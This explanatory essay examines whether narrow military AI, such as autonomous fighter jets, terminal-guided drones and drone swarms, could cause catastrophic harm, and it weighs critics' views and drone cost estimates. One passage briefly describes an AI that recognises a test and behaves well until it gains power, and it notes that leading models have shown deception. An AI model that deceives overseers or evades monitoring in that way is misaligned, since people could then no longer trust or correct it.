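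I think this reply succeeds for most kinds of transformational harm, but a human strategist does change the danger.

A human dictator can direct only a limited number of machines, has to sleep, grows old, and depends on colleagues who may betray him, so opponents can hope to outlast his rule. An AI agent might have none of these weaknesses.

Carlsmith also gives reasons why developers might not stop at narrow systems. Planning and strategic awareness are useful for many tasks, and building them in may be the most efficient way to get good performance. But specialised machines often work better in places like factories, and tasks such as translation don't seem to need either. He expects any dangerous AI planners to arrive in a world already full of other AI systems, which may have large effects of their own.

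### The complaint about distraction

If only general systems can do the worst harm, campaigning against autonomous weapons may look like a waste of effort. In August 2017 Elon Musk and more than 100 experts asked the United Nations to ban such weapons. In response, Bogosian argued on a forum for effective altruists, people who try to do as much good as they can with limited time and money, that they shouldn't work to stop these weapons. He was also unhappy that the Future of Life Institute, a charity concerned with risks from advanced AI, had put effort into publicising the case against them.

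The complaint makes sense to someone who accepts Bostrom's argument, because few people work on extreme risks from AI, and talk of killer robots may lead the public to picture the danger as a metal soldier with a gun. But Brookings makes the opposite complaint, that policymakers should spend most of their time on risks more urgent than extinction. It repeats a remark attributed to the AI researcher Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about existential risk from AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

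Both complaints assume that the two subjects compete for attention. But work on one could also help the other, since a treaty on autonomous weapons would give rival governments practice in limiting military software, which they might later need to do for general systems. In any case, both complaints are about what charities should prioritize, not whether a swarm can destroy a city.

### AI as normal technology

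The other group of critics doubts that even general AI would change the world suddenly. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They also call electricity and the internet normal technologies, and they expect AI to have effects on that scale over decades, while people and institutions keep control of it.

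"AI as Normal Technology" separates the invention of AI methods from the development of useful products, the decision to adopt those products, and their spread through society. Each stage has its own speed limits. Nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity had barely raised measured productivity, because factory owners first had to redesign their buildings and reorganise their workers. AlphaZero learned to play board games in hours, but self-driving cars took more than two decades to improve through a similar cycle of practice and feedback, because mistakes on real roads are dangerous.

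Good test results can also mislead. The health software company Epic sold hospitals a program for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program seemed accurate in the company's own tests but missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. One clue it had learned to use was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, which doesn't help a doctor who hasn't yet noticed the disease.

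Narayanan and Kapoor also reject the close link between intelligence and power. They define power as the ability to modify one's environment, and point out that knowledge and tools have made modern humans far more powerful than their distant ancestors, despite much the same biology. They accept that AI capabilities may increase indefinitely, but think people can limit how much power AI systems get through audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic shutdowns.

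Narayanan and Kapoor apply this to Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI that turns the world's resources into paperclips. Suppose someone tells a robot to fetch paperclips from a shop as quickly as possible, and it ignores traffic laws or steals the paperclips. Its owners would shut it down long before they trusted it with anything important. This argument works well for a system that misunderstands instructions, but less well for one that recognises a test and behaves until it has more power. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that leading models have already shown some deception, and regard it as an engineering problem that developers can detect and fix.

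Narayanan and Kapoor's September 2025 update, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explains that their argument doesn't depend on AI progress slowing down. Even a system that improved its own design couldn't remove external obstacles such as regulations and slow-moving organisations. They also distinguish making a capability available from getting people to use it. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered models that reason at length before answering, fewer than 1% of its users used them on a given day. Narayanan and Kapoor apply the framework to every kind of AI, but they concede that it may be wrong, and is more likely to be if AI achieves recursive self-improvement.

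The writer Scott Alexander objected to Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction that AI wouldn't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections. He argued that evolution never selected humans for forecasting, so there is no reason to think they are near the limit. Narayanan and Kapoor replied that human ability depends on tools as well as biology, and that skilled teams with fairly simple software can already extract most of the useful information from the data. They think Alexander's response mostly fails to address their argument.

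*Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, a forum post, argues that the Industrial Revolution may be a poor guide to AI. When machines replaced muscle power, people moved to work that used their brains, but if machines take over brain work too, it isn't clear what people will move to. In *AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026), oliviahelens suggests that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true, though that wouldn't show that its argument is wrong.

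### Does the argument cover weapons?

Narayanan and Kapoor agree that military AI is an area of concern, but they exclude it from their analysis because it involves classified capabilities and unusual dynamics that need deeper study. Their case for gradual change therefore doesn't directly address fighter jets and drones.

Some of the limits they describe on the spread of AI are weaker in war. They cite the European Union's AI Act as a limit on high-risk uses, but it doesn't apply to systems used only for military purposes. They also argue that unsafe companies tend to lose out, as when Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, but an army that bombs the wrong house doesn't face the same market pressure. Reliability still matters to soldiers, who don't want weapons that attack their own side, and armies can be slow to reorganise. Slow diffusion is therefore plausible in peacetime, but a country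 that is losing a war has strong reasons to take risks.

People who think narrow AI is enough can accept the claim that power comes from use, because a government that deploys a hundred thousand drones is using them. If tools and access matter more than intelligence, that also weakens Bostrom's case for generality.

Institutions can learn from a disaster only if society survives the first failure and the government wants to fix the problem. After the 2010 flash crash, for example, regulators introduced new circuit breakers, which halt trading when prices move too fast. But a regime that relies on automated police to stay in power has no interest in restricting them.

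Narayanan and Kapoor list concentration of power, mass surveillance and support for authoritarianism among the risks of AI. They consider these less severe than catastrophic risks, but more important if AI is a normal technology. They doubt that such risks are existential. A lasting loss of political freedom would still be a transformational harm, even if it happened slowly.

They also distinguish speculative risks, whose true probability might be zero, from risks such as nuclear war, where the uncertainty is about how events will unfold. They put catastrophic misalignment in the speculative category. If narrow military AI makes nuclear war more likely, it adds to a danger they already consider real.

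The views of the two groups of critics also lead to opposite policies. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that defending against superintelligence means concentrating control over AI, whereas defending against people who misuse AI means spreading power and access more widely. Neither approach transfers easily to autonomous weapons. Tight control could leave a few people in command of an automated army, and wide access could let terrorists obtain armed drones.

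### Six questions of fact

The three views differ on several questions that evidence can at least partly answer:

1. How much can autonomous fighter jets and drones do without people, and how badly do they fail in unfamiliar conditions?
2. Could drone swarms kill as many people as weapons of mass destruction, or would defences and logistics stop them first?
3. Could a few people use automated forces to take and keep power, or would they still need the cooperation of many others?
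4. Does military AI make war between nuclear powers more likely?
5. Could machines copy themselves beyond human control without consciousness or general intelligence?
6. Are language models, and the robots that run on them, still narrow?

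## What autonomous fighter jets and drones can do, and what still needs people

By the end of 2026, software had flown real fighter jets in mock combat in the United States and Sweden, and uncrewed jets had fired air-to-air missiles in the United States, Turkey and Australia. In Ukraine, cheap drones were steering themselves through the last part of an attack. All of these systems are narrow, and how dangerous they could be depends on how much of a war they can fight without people. Besides flying, fighting a war requires finding the enemy, choosing targets, deciding to shoot, and repairing and resupplying the machines.

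### How a dogfighting program learns

Lockheed Martin's entry in the AlphaDogfight Trials was trained by reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error. The program set its four flight controls, the simulator calculated where both aircraft would go next, and the program received a numerical reward. Over many thousands of fights, it shifted towards the actions that tended to earn the most reward.

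The tournament's simulator gave a reward only for damaging the other aircraft. A beginner flying more or less at random almost never points its nose at an opponent for long enough to do that, so it might never earn anything to learn from. Pope and colleagues dealt with this by "reward shaping", which means adding smaller rewards for behaviour that leads towards a kill. They drew on the advice of fighter pilots. For the parts of the program that specialise in shooting, the reward is the sum of four terms:

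- *Aim.* The penalty is (θ/180)^(4/9), where θ is the angle in degrees between the aircraft's nose and the opponent. It is 0 when the nose points straight at the opponent and 1 when it points directly away. The exponent makes the last few degrees count most. Turning from 18 degrees off target to 1.8 degrees reduces the penalty by 0.23, but a turn of the same size that starts from directly away reduces it by only 0.04.
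- *Own gun.* The program earns a bonus while it has the opponent lined up within range.
- *Opponent's gun.* It pays a penalty while the opponent has it lined up.
- *Altitude.* The penalty is close to zero well above 1,300 feet, 2 at 1,300 feet and almost 4 at 1,000 feet, the altitude below which an aircraft loses the fight.

Two of the program's three specialists use this formula. The aggressive one gets a larger reward for shots at close range, while the conservative one gets the same reward at any distance within range. The third is rewarded mainly for getting behind the opponent, in a position pilots call the control zone because the opponent can do nothing to break it. Another part of the program chooses among the three specialists ten times a second.

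Training started with easy, scripted opponents and moved on to harder ones, including earlier versions of the program and imitations of rival companies' entries. Each specialist took up to a month to train. Pope and colleagues then tested the submitted version in 300 fights against an early version of itself and two of its specialists. It won 191, lost 57 and drew 52, so it could be beaten even in its own simulator.

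Little of this skill would be useful outside dogfighting, because the program has never had to search for an enemy or recognise a friend. Even within dogfighting, how well each specialist did depended on the starting positions and the opponent.

Its skill also depended on the computer it ran on. When the team moved the program to a different type of graphics chip, the same inputs produced outputs that differed by about one part in a million. Repeated fifty times a second, those differences sometimes turned a win into a loss. The team fixed the problem by cutting off the extra decimal places, but the problem shows how closely such a program can fit its training conditions.

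The training method transfers to new jobs much better than the trained skill. Lockheed's team planned to add uncertain information to the simulator, along with models of quadcopters, small fixed-wing drones and the F-22 fighter. Engineers with a good simulator and a sensible reward can train another narrow program for another job, so an air force could collect many such programs without having a general one. But simulators model aerodynamics much better than they predict a clever enemy's next move, so the method probably suits flying better than strategy.

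### What happened in the AlphaDogfight Trials

*AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) is the organisers' own account, written at the Johns Hopkins University Applied Physics Laboratory, which built the simulator and a series of practice opponents for DARPA. The simplest opponent flew straight and level, and the best had learned by fighting its own earlier versions. After four months, the leading teams' programs were producing something resembling the basic manoeuvres of human fighter pilots.

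Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin in the final by 16 kills to 4, largely through accurate gun attacks from the front. Heron's program then fought a human pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the F-16 Weapons Instructor Course, in five fights that started with neither side at an advantage. The program usually won at the merge, the moment when the two aircraft first meet. Banger survived the early passes only in the fifth fight, by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane in which the aircraft were turning, but he still lost.

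Several features of the contest favoured the machine:

- *Information.* DeMay and colleagues call the program's perfect information about the other aircraft unrealistic. They gave Banger a virtual-reality headset whose displays were meant to match what the program knew, but he had to look at those displays and interpret them, while the program received numbers.
- *The gun.* The simulated gun had no bullets that could miss or run out.
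- *Head-on attacks.* US pilots train under rules that forbid gun attacks from the front, because of the risk of collision. Heron's program had no such habit to overcome, and no life to lose.

*AI Versus Ace* reports that the rules barred the programs from learning during the tournament. This put the software at a disadvantage against Banger, who could change his tactics between fights.

Luck is an unlikely explanation for the result, even with only five fights against one pilot, because Lockheed's different software won its own match by the same score. The trials are good evidence that software can aim and react better than an expert in a duel where each side knows where the other is, but they provide very little evidence about combat in which either side might be hidden, out of fuel or outnumbered. DeMay and colleagues write that technical and cultural obstacles remained, and that the goal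 was to have machines fight alongside pilots rather than replace them.

### The X-62A test flights

DARPA had run the tournament to prepare for a larger program, Air Combat Evolution, which put similar software into the X-62A, an F-16 modified for testing. The first flights were in December 2022. The testers reported no major problems but, as they had expected, saw "some differences compared to simulation-based results" (DARPA, 2023).

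The X-62A made 21 test flights between then and September 2023, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (2024). Engineers revised the software overnight and loaded it into the aircraft the next morning. Flying's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that they changed more than 100,000 lines in total. In September 2023 the X-62A fought a crewed F-16 for the first time. It both attacked and defended, and the two aircraft came as close as 2,000 feet. For comparison, the gun in the 2020 simulator did the most damage at 500 feet.

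In April 2024, DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* announced the first real flights in which AI flew an F-16 against a human-piloted one at dogfighting range. Two pilots sat in the cockpit of the AI-flown jet, the X-62A, to monitor the systems and switch between AI programs. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that they could disconnect the AI at any time but never needed to during the dogfights. The Secretary of the Air Force rode in the aircraft in May 2024.

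The X-62A flights show that a program trained in simulation can fly a real fighter through violent manoeuvres near another aircraft without its safety pilots having to step in. They can't confirm the five-to-none scores from the simulator, because officials declined to tell reporters how often the X-62A had beaten the crewed F-16. The program manager said the purpose of the flights was to show that such software could be tested safely in air combat.

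The overnight revisions are also an example of engineers adapting a narrow system that can't adapt itself. This works as long as the engineers survive, understand what went wrong and have time to fix it.

### Saab's Gripen and combat beyond visual range

In most modern air combat, the pilots never see each other. They detect the enemy on radar, fire missiles from tens of kilometres away, and turn to avoid any missiles fired back. Deciding when to approach, shoot and leave matters more than turning tightly.

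In May and June 2025 the Swedish manufacturer Saab tested Centaur, software from the German company Helsing, for long-range air combat on its Gripen E fighter. TWZ's *Saab’s Gripen Tests AI In Long-Range Air-To-Air Engagements* (2025) describes three flights, the last on 3 June against a crewed Gripen D. Centaur flew the manoeuvres and then signalled the pilot to fire. The missiles were simulated, and the pilot remained in command of the aircraft.

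The information available in this test was more realistic than in the 2020 tournament. The Gripen's own sensors tracked the target, with help from a radar aircraft, and in some runs the testers cut off the outside data to test Centaur without it. They also varied the distance, speed and angle at which the two fighters met. But Saab released no score. Its chief innovation officer, who is a test pilot, said it was "not a given" that a human would beat an AI-supported opponent. Saab sells the aircraft, so his statement is a sales claim as well as a professional opinion.

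Accounts of the flights conflict. Saab's press release, reprinted by Joint Forces News as *Saab Achieves AI Milestone with Gripen E* (2025), describes three flights in which Centaur controlled the Gripen. But Shephard Media's *Saab and Helsing hail world-first as Gripen E aircraft flies with ‘Centaur’* (2025) reports that the first two used a simulator, and that in the third a pilot followed Centaur's commands. If Shephard Media is right, Centaur never controlled the real aircraft itself. Saab was present at the tests, unlike Shephard Media, but it also had a reason to make them sound impressive.

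Later flights make that dispute less important. In November 2026 Saab announced that its own program had controlled a Gripen E in flight during combat scenarios beyond visual range. Airforce Technology's *Saab tests in-house AI agent in Gripen E beyond-visual-range trials* gives no wins or losses. NewsInfo.Ru's *Шведский Saab вывел ИИ за пределы симуляций*, which relays a report by the trade magazine FlightGlobal, adds that the software practised suppressing enemy air defences. If so, Saab is extending the method to a second combat task.

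Saab expects operational testing or use within months, according to Shephard Media's *Saab’s flight-tested AI agents signal new era of crewed-uncrewed fighter systems*. Helsing is developing an uncrewed combat jet, the CA-1KA. Dagens PS's *Daniel Ek bakom hemlig AI-drönare* puts its first flight in early 2027 and its entry into service in 2029.

### Uncrewed jets that carry missiles

The US Air Force's main autonomous fighter project is the Collaborative Combat Aircraft (CCA), an uncrewed jet that flies alongside crewed fighters, carries extra sensors and missiles, and takes some of the risks pilots would otherwise take. The first two designs are General Atomics' FQ-42 and Anduril's FQ-44. Prototypes of both flew in the second half of 2025. One of General Atomics' prototypes later crashed, which interrupted the company's tests in 2026 (45eNord.ca, *L'USAF commande la production du FQ-42 de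 General Atomics et du FQ-44*, 2026).

In June 2026 the Air Force ordered both designs into production. Military Times' *US Air Force awards first CCA production contracts to General Atomics, Anduril* (2026) gives a target of more than 150 combat-capable aircraft by the end of the decade and about 1,000 in the long run. The Air Force had not yet chosen the software that would fly them. Three companies began competing to supply it, and the Air Force plans to name a main supplier by summer 2027. The Air Force owns the common software framework, so it can move a program from one aircraft to another or replace it with a better one. This makes upgrades easier, but it would also let a single supplier's mistake spread quickly through the fleet.

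The Air Force calls these aircraft semi-autonomous. In a test in October 2026, for example, an F-22 pilot sent broad tactical orders to one YFQ-44A, whose software worked out the manoeuvres and carried out simulated combat tasks. ExecutiveGov's *F-22 Pilot Directs YFQ-44A CCA in Airborne Control Test* compares the pilot to a quarterback, the player who directs an American football team's attack. The pilot no longer has to fly the second aircraft but still has to decide what it should do. The test was modest, because the value of this approach depends on one person directing several aircraft, and this pilot directed only one.

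Both prototypes have fired an AIM-120, the standard US radar-guided air-to-air missile. The YFQ-44A did so in July 2026 and the YFQ-42A in November, when it became the first aircraft of its type to launch one from an internal bay. The November target was digital, not a real aircraft (Stassis, 2026, *YFQ-42A Vengeance becomes first CCA to fire air-to-air munition from internal weapons*). Before that launch, testers had flown the jet with dummy weapons to check, among other things, that it carried out its operators' commands precisely (Airforce Technology, *YFQ-42 CCA launches AIM-120 from internal bay*). That check did not test whether the jet could choose its own targets.

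*YFQ-42A Vengeance Fires Its First Missile And Did It From Its Weapons* (Rogoway, 2026) reports that Turkey and Australia had fired missiles from drones at real targets before the YFQ-42A fired its first. In late November 2025, Turkey's Kızılelma, made by Baykar, shot down a jet-powered target drone with a radar-guided missile. In December, Boeing's MQ-28 Ghost Bat destroyed a target drone with an AIM-120 missile in the Australian test. According to Boeing, an operator aboard an E-7A radar aircraft had authority over that attack. A crewed fighter supplied targeting data.

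These shots are progress in hardware, and they show that a jet doesn't need a pilot on board to destroy another aircraft at long range. But on a test range, everybody knows in advance which aircraft is the target. In a war, the sky may also contain airliners, friendly jets and decoys, and telling the target apart from them is harder than launching a missile.

### Why jamming makes drones more autonomous

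Small attack drones in Ukraine began with almost no autonomy. The most common kind is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, a small quadcopter carrying explosives. The pilot watches its camera feed through goggles and steers it by radio into a vehicle, a trench or a person. The radio link carries the video and the commands, so an enemy who breaks the link usually stops the attack.

A defender's jammer becomes more effective as a drone approaches, because in open air the strength of a radio signal falls with the square of distance. Suppose the pilot is 10 kilometres from the drone, and a jammer of equal power sits on a tank 100 metres from it. The jammer is a hundred times closer, so the drone receives its signal ten thousand times more strongly than the pilot's. Hills and buildings can also block the pilot's signal as the drone dives towards its target. The link is therefore most likely to fail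 in the last seconds, when the pilot most needs it to steer the drone onto the target.

Terminal guidance is software that steers the drone in the last seconds of its flight. The pilot flies the drone towards the target and marks the target on the screen. The software stores an image of the marked area, searches each new frame for the closest match, and steers to keep that match in the centre. All the calculation happens on a small computer aboard, so the drone can carry on if the radio link is jammed or fails. Smoke, darkness or a sudden change in the target's appearance may still make it lose the target.

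Terminal guidance is very narrow AI. The program doesn't need to recognize a tank as a tank, because it follows whatever the pilot has marked. A drone with terminal guidance isn't an autonomous weapon in the sense used here, because a person has already chosen the target.

Armies can also get around jamming without AI. From 2024 Russia widely used drones that trail a thin fibre-optic cable, and Ukraine followed. The cable carries the video and the commands, so radio jamming has no effect and a human stays in control until impact. But the spool is heavy, the cable can snag or break, and its length limits how far the drone can go. An army can use both cables and terminal guidance against jamming. A drone on a cable still needs its own pilot until the end of the flight, whereas better software could eventually let one pilot handle many drones.

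### How much terminal guidance helps

The often-repeated claim that AI guidance raises a drone's chance of hitting its target from 10–20% to 70–80% comes from Kateryna Bondar's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* (2025), a study for the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Bondar adds that a crew may then need only one or two drones for a target that used to take eight or nine.

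The figures are at least consistent with each other. If each unguided drone has a 15% chance of hitting and the attempts are independent, a crew needs nine drones for about a 77% chance of at least one hit. One guided drone with a 75% chance does almost as well. On average, a crew would use about 6.7 unguided drones per hit, compared with 1.3 guided ones, so the same number of drones would hit five times as many targets if they were guided.

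But Bondar relied heavily on interviews with people in Ukraine's military and arms industry. Nobody assigned guided and unguided drones at random to similar targets, so crews may have given the better drones to their best pilots or used them in better weather. Manufacturers also have an interest in high figures. The baseline success rate is uncertain too. Jack Watling and Nick Reynolds of the Royal United Services Institute, a British defence think tank, reported in February 2025 that between 60 and 80% of Ukrainian FPV drones failed to reach their target, which implies that 20 to 40% reached it. Depending on which figures are right, guidance might multiply the success rate by about two to eight.

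Watling and Reynolds found that most of the drones that did strike an armoured vehicle failed to destroy it. The direction of the effect is still easy to believe because it follows from how jamming works, but the size of the improvement is only a rough estimate until someone publishes a proper comparison. Even a doubling would matter to an army that uses hundreds of thousands of drones.

### Drones that search for targets

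A drone that looks for its own target goes a step further, though the idea is older than modern AI. Israel's Harpy, a weapon from the 1990s, circles over an area until it detects a radar transmitting, then dives onto it. No person picks the particular radar. The Harpy can do this because a radar, unlike a truck or a soldier, emits a distinctive signal.

Ukraine's military intelligence agency reported in June 2025 that Russia's V2U drone can search for and select targets by itself, apparently using cameras and image recognition. The agency had examined V2Us that Russia used on the front. It said the drone navigates by comparing what its camera sees with stored pictures of the terrain, so it depends much less on satellite navigation, which Ukraine can jam. The drone's computer is a Chinese-made board with a commercial Nvidia processor.

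If that account is right, the V2U is an autonomous weapon that has already been used in war. Investigators can identify a processor and a camera from the wreckage, and may be able to recover some of the software. It is much harder to establish how often the drone selected a target without human help, how often it selected correctly, and whether it attacked anything it shouldn't have. Neither side has published those rates, and Ukraine has reasons to emphasise how threatening Russian weapons are. The V2U is therefore evidence that Russia has used an autonomous weapon, but not that the weapon works well.

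Chinese state television has shown one soldier directing about 200 drones. China arranged this demonstration to impress people, and it hasn't fought a war in which it could have used such a swarm. "Directing" could mean that the soldier sends the group to an area and the drones only keep formation, which drones in light shows have done for years. It would be much more impressive if the drones found different targets, divided them up and kept working when some were shot down or jammed, but a broadcast isn't enough to establish that.

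The confirmed numbers in combat are far smaller. The *Wall Street Journal* reported in September 2025 that Ukrainian forces had used software from the company Swarmer more than a hundred times, typically with three drones in a group. Soldiers chose the target, and the drones coordinated the attack among themselves. When Ukraine attacked Russian bomber bases with 117 drones in June 2025, President Zelensky said it had used a corresponding number of operators. The attack was not a swarm in the strict sense, because people flew the drones separately.

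The difference between 3 and 200 may not last. Coordination is mostly a software problem, and an army that can do it with 3 drones has good reasons to try 30. But each extra drone makes communication harder, and jammers interfere with the radio links between drones as well as the link to a pilot.

### Which jobs are automated

The evidence for autonomy is strongest for flying and weakest for what happens before and after an attack. No system described here decides whether to go to war, or when and where to attack, and US policy requires commanders to exercise appropriate human judgement over the use of force. This limit is partly a matter of choice, because an army could order its drones to attack anything that moves in a given area, and one person's decision could then lead to thousands of deaths.

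Repair and supply get much less attention than dogfights, but they may limit machines acting alone more. A jet needs fuel, missiles, spare parts and a ground crew, and a quadcopter needs a charged battery, explosives and somebody to attach them. Ukraine and Russia both use robotic ground vehicles to carry supplies to the front, but people usually steer them by remote control and load them by hand. An automated force that acted against its owners would therefore soon run out of supplies and working machines unless it could make people serve it. Owners whose force still obeys them can keep it running by paying mechanics and factory workers.

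The table shows how far each job is automated as of late 2026. "Automated" means that software does the job once a person has started the mission. "Partly automated" means that people and software share the job, or that only some systems can do it alone. "Human" means that people do the job, with or without ordinary tools.

| Function | Fighter jets | Small attack drones |
|---|---|---|
| Flying | Automated in tests, at dogfighting range and beyond visual range | Partly automated: pilots fly most of the route, and software often flies the last part |
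| Finding targets | Partly automated: sensors track aircraft, with data from other aircraft and people | Partly automated: mostly people watching video, but the V2U reportedly searches by itself |
| Choosing targets | Human in the tests described | Partly automated: usually human, with exceptions such as the Harpy and, reportedly, the V2U |
| Attacking | Partly automated: software manoeuvres and signals when to fire, and a person authorises the shot | Automated after target lock on drones with terminal guidance; human on the rest |
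| Deciding to fight | Human | Human |
| Repair | Human | Human |
| Supply | Human | Human, with some delivery by remote-controlled vehicles |

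## Whether drone swarms could kill on the scale of weapons of mass destruction

A small attack drone usually kills one person or a few, so drones could kill as many people as a nuclear or chemical weapon only if an attacker used a great many of them. As long as every drone needs its own pilot, flying ten thousand at once takes ten thousand pilots. Software that finds and attacks people by itself would remove that limit. The death toll would then depend mostly on how many drones the attacker could buy, launch and get past the defences.

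*Are Drone Swarms Weapons of Mass Destruction?* (Kallenborn, 2020), a study for the US Air Force, gives two death tolls for comparison. Chemical weapons killed about 90,000 people in the First World War. The atomic bomb dropped on Hiroshima killed about 20,000 soldiers and between 70,000 and 126,000 civilians.

### The "Slaughterbots" exchange

In November 2017 the Future of Life Institute released *Slaughterbots*, a short fictional film. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, was the main person behind it. In the opening scene, a chief executive shows an audience a tiny armed drone that recognises faces (Crowder, 2017). Later in the film, terrorists get hold of such drones and use them for mass killings. Russell appears at the end to ask viewers to support a ban. By the end of 2018 the film had more than 70 million views.

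Russell worries more about small drones than about autonomous tanks. He told Breaking Defense (2019) that he thinks of autonomous tanks mainly as weapons for wars between major powers. Removing the crew makes a tank somewhat smaller and cheaper, but not enough for a government to stockpile vast numbers in secret or for terrorists to build them in garages. He thinks small drones could be cheap enough for both.

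Paul Scharre, who had helped to write the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, replied a month after the film in CNAS's *Why You Shouldn't Fear 'Slaughterbots'* (2017), and called it "very much science fiction". He agreed that the basic technology existed. But the film also needs four further assumptions, which Mind Matters' *Slaughterbots* (2018) quotes from his article and which he thought ranged from questionable to "completely fanciful":

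- Governments will mass-produce tiny lethal drones as weapons of mass destruction.
- Nobody will have an effective defence against them.
- Governments can't keep military-grade weapons away from terrorists.
- Terrorists can launch large, coordinated attacks.

Scharre conceded that terrorists could turn hobby drones into crude autonomous weapons, and that nobody could prevent it. He compared this to terrorists driving cars into crowds, which suggests dozens of deaths, not thousands.

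Russell, the physicist Max Tegmark and two colleagues disputed most of this in early 2018. They argued that governments might well want large drone armies, that defence is hard, and that terrorists could acquire enough drones for a coordinated attack. *The Perils Of Loitering Ord(i)nances* (2018), a blog post, reprints parts of their reply, including their argument that once one operator can launch thousands of drones instead of piloting one, production will rise sharply and an arms race will make the drones smaller and much cheaper. They also doubted that governments could quickly develop cheap defences for wide areas. They compared the situation to that of Britain early in the Second World War, which had strong reasons to want a defence against bombers but still lost more than 40,000 civilians to German bombing in the Blitz.

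Russell and his colleagues correctly predicted mass production, but they expected autonomy to cause it, and mass production came first. Ukraine and Russia now use huge numbers of small attack drones, and people still steer most of them. These drones are meant for killing soldiers and destroying vehicles, not for wiping out cities, so Scharre's doubt about governments' motives still holds. His doubt about terrorists has held up less well for small attacks than for large ones. Kallenborn reports that the Islamic State carried out more than 100 drone attacks in a single month during the battle for Mosul, but it flew those drones without the coordination shown in the film.

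### Turchin's model

Alexey Turchin, who studies existential risk, took the question to its extreme in 2018. Turchin, in *Could slaughterbots wipe out humanity?*, starts with a deliberately oversimplified model in which nobody defends themselves and the attacker needs no motive. He rounds the world's population up to 10 billion and assumes that each drone kills one person and destroys itself. Small drones with cameras then cost about $30, so the bill is:

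10 billion × $30 = $300 billion

Turchin thinks even a superpower couldn't afford this amount, which doesn't include the cost of getting the drones to everyone on Earth. The largest American military projects cost more than $100 billion over several years, so he takes $100 billion as the most a superpower could pay. That would allow $10 for each of 10 billion drones. He expects mass production to reach this price, and thinks even $1 is possible.

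All of this assumes that every drone reaches its target. Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety, reports that 75% of some types of drone never do. If only a quarter get through, the attacker needs 40 billion drones, and the most each can cost under Turchin's ceiling falls to $2.50.

| Price of one drone | Cost if every drone arrives | Cost if a quarter arrive |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | $5 trillion | $20 trillion |
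| $30 | $300 billion | $1.2 trillion |
| $10 | $100 billion | $400 billion |
| $2.50 | $25 billion | $100 billion |

The top row uses the price Choussat gives for a small attack drone in 2026. The world's governments spent about $2.7 trillion on their armed forces in 2024, according to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, so $20 trillion is more than seven years of global military spending.

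Even four drones per person wouldn't be enough to kill everyone if each drone were assigned one target and failures were independent. If p is the chance that one drone arrives, the chance that all n drones sent after someone fail is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.25 and n = 4, this is about 0.32, so nearly a third of humanity would survive. Sixteen drones per person would leave 1% alive, or about 100 million people. Drones that could tell one another who was still alive would waste fewer attacks, but coordination on that scale is far beyond what armies have demonstrated.

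Turchin knows that the simple model leaves out most of the difficulties. He takes the common objections and turns each one into a condition that would have to hold before drones could become a global risk:

- *Cheap drones.* A basic drone costs less than $10, and perhaps less than $1.
- *Long range.* Drones can reach people more than a thousand kilometres away.
- *Weak defence.* Drones can get through the defences and outnumber the protected targets.
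- *Delayed general AI.* Superintelligence arrives at least several years after narrow AI that is good enough to steer a small drone.
- *A world in conflict.* An arms race, a world war or widespread state failure leads someone to build huge swarms, and an order, a mistake or a cyberattack turns them on civilians.

He concludes that drones alone could cause human extinction but probably won't, and puts the chance at about 1%. He doesn't derive this number or say what period it covers. Five independent conditions with a 40% chance each would give about 1%, but these conditions aren't independent, because a world war would also increase production and lower prices. The 1% is best read as "unlikely, but not negligible".

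Turchin thinks drones are much more likely to be one of several causes of a catastrophe than the only cause. In a third world war, nuclear weapons would destroy cities and bunkers, biological weapons might spread to remote places, and drones could attack people scattered in between. Humanity could survive drones killing nine people in ten, but perhaps not if it also faced the other weapons. He gives no probability for this scenario, and most of the danger in it comes from the war.

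His most direct argument for the danger of narrow AI is a program of a few lines that would find a human, kill the human, and repeat. If a robot army already existed worldwide, he argues, the software that turned it against everyone wouldn't have to be superintelligent. This is true, but most of the difficulty is in finding people, which is easy in a crowded street and much harder a month later, when the survivors are in hiding and the drones need charging and repair. The program also depends on an army that somebody else has designed, built and stationed within reach of every person on Earth.

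### Drone output and prices

Turchin wrote that advances in manufacturing could make it possible to build tens of billions of small military drones in the 2020s. He cited a forecast that companies would sell 67 million consumer drones in 2021 and that sales would double every two years. Even if sales had followed that forecast, companies would have sold only about 3.5 billion drones by the end of 2029.

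Military purchases are much smaller. Ukraine's defence ministry said in March 2025 that it had bought more than 1.5 million first-person-view drones in 2024 and planned to buy about 4.5 million in 2025, for roughly $2.6 billion. At the rate planned for 2025, buying 10 billion would take more than 2,000 years. If the whole world bought drones at ten times that rate, it would take more than 200 years.

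The Ukrainian plan works out at about $580 per drone, close to the $500 that Choussat gives for 2026 and about fifty times Turchin's target of $10. The comparison may somewhat overstate the gap, because these drones have to damage vehicles as well as kill people, and an attacker interested only in civilians might accept a less capable one. But Turchin's $30 drone was a consumer product, and a weapon also has to find its target and survive the flight.

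Mass production alone probably won't bring the price of a drone down to $10. Turchin used a rule of thumb under which the price falls sevenfold when output rises a thousandfold, or by about 18% with each doubling. By that rule, raising output from 4.5 million drones a year to 4.5 billion would lower the price from $500 to about $70 each. To reach $10, manufacturers would have to double their output twenty times, to nearly 5 trillion drones a year, or several hundred for every person alive. A $10 weapon would therefore have to be a different and much simpler machine.

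Present drones are still dangerous. *Drones* (2024), a blog post, says that the war in Ukraine had "not yet produced" slaughterbots but had made precise strikes much cheaper. Although $500 per strike is far too expensive for an attack on all humanity, it makes an attack on a single neighbourhood cheap.

### Why indiscriminate attack needs less autonomy

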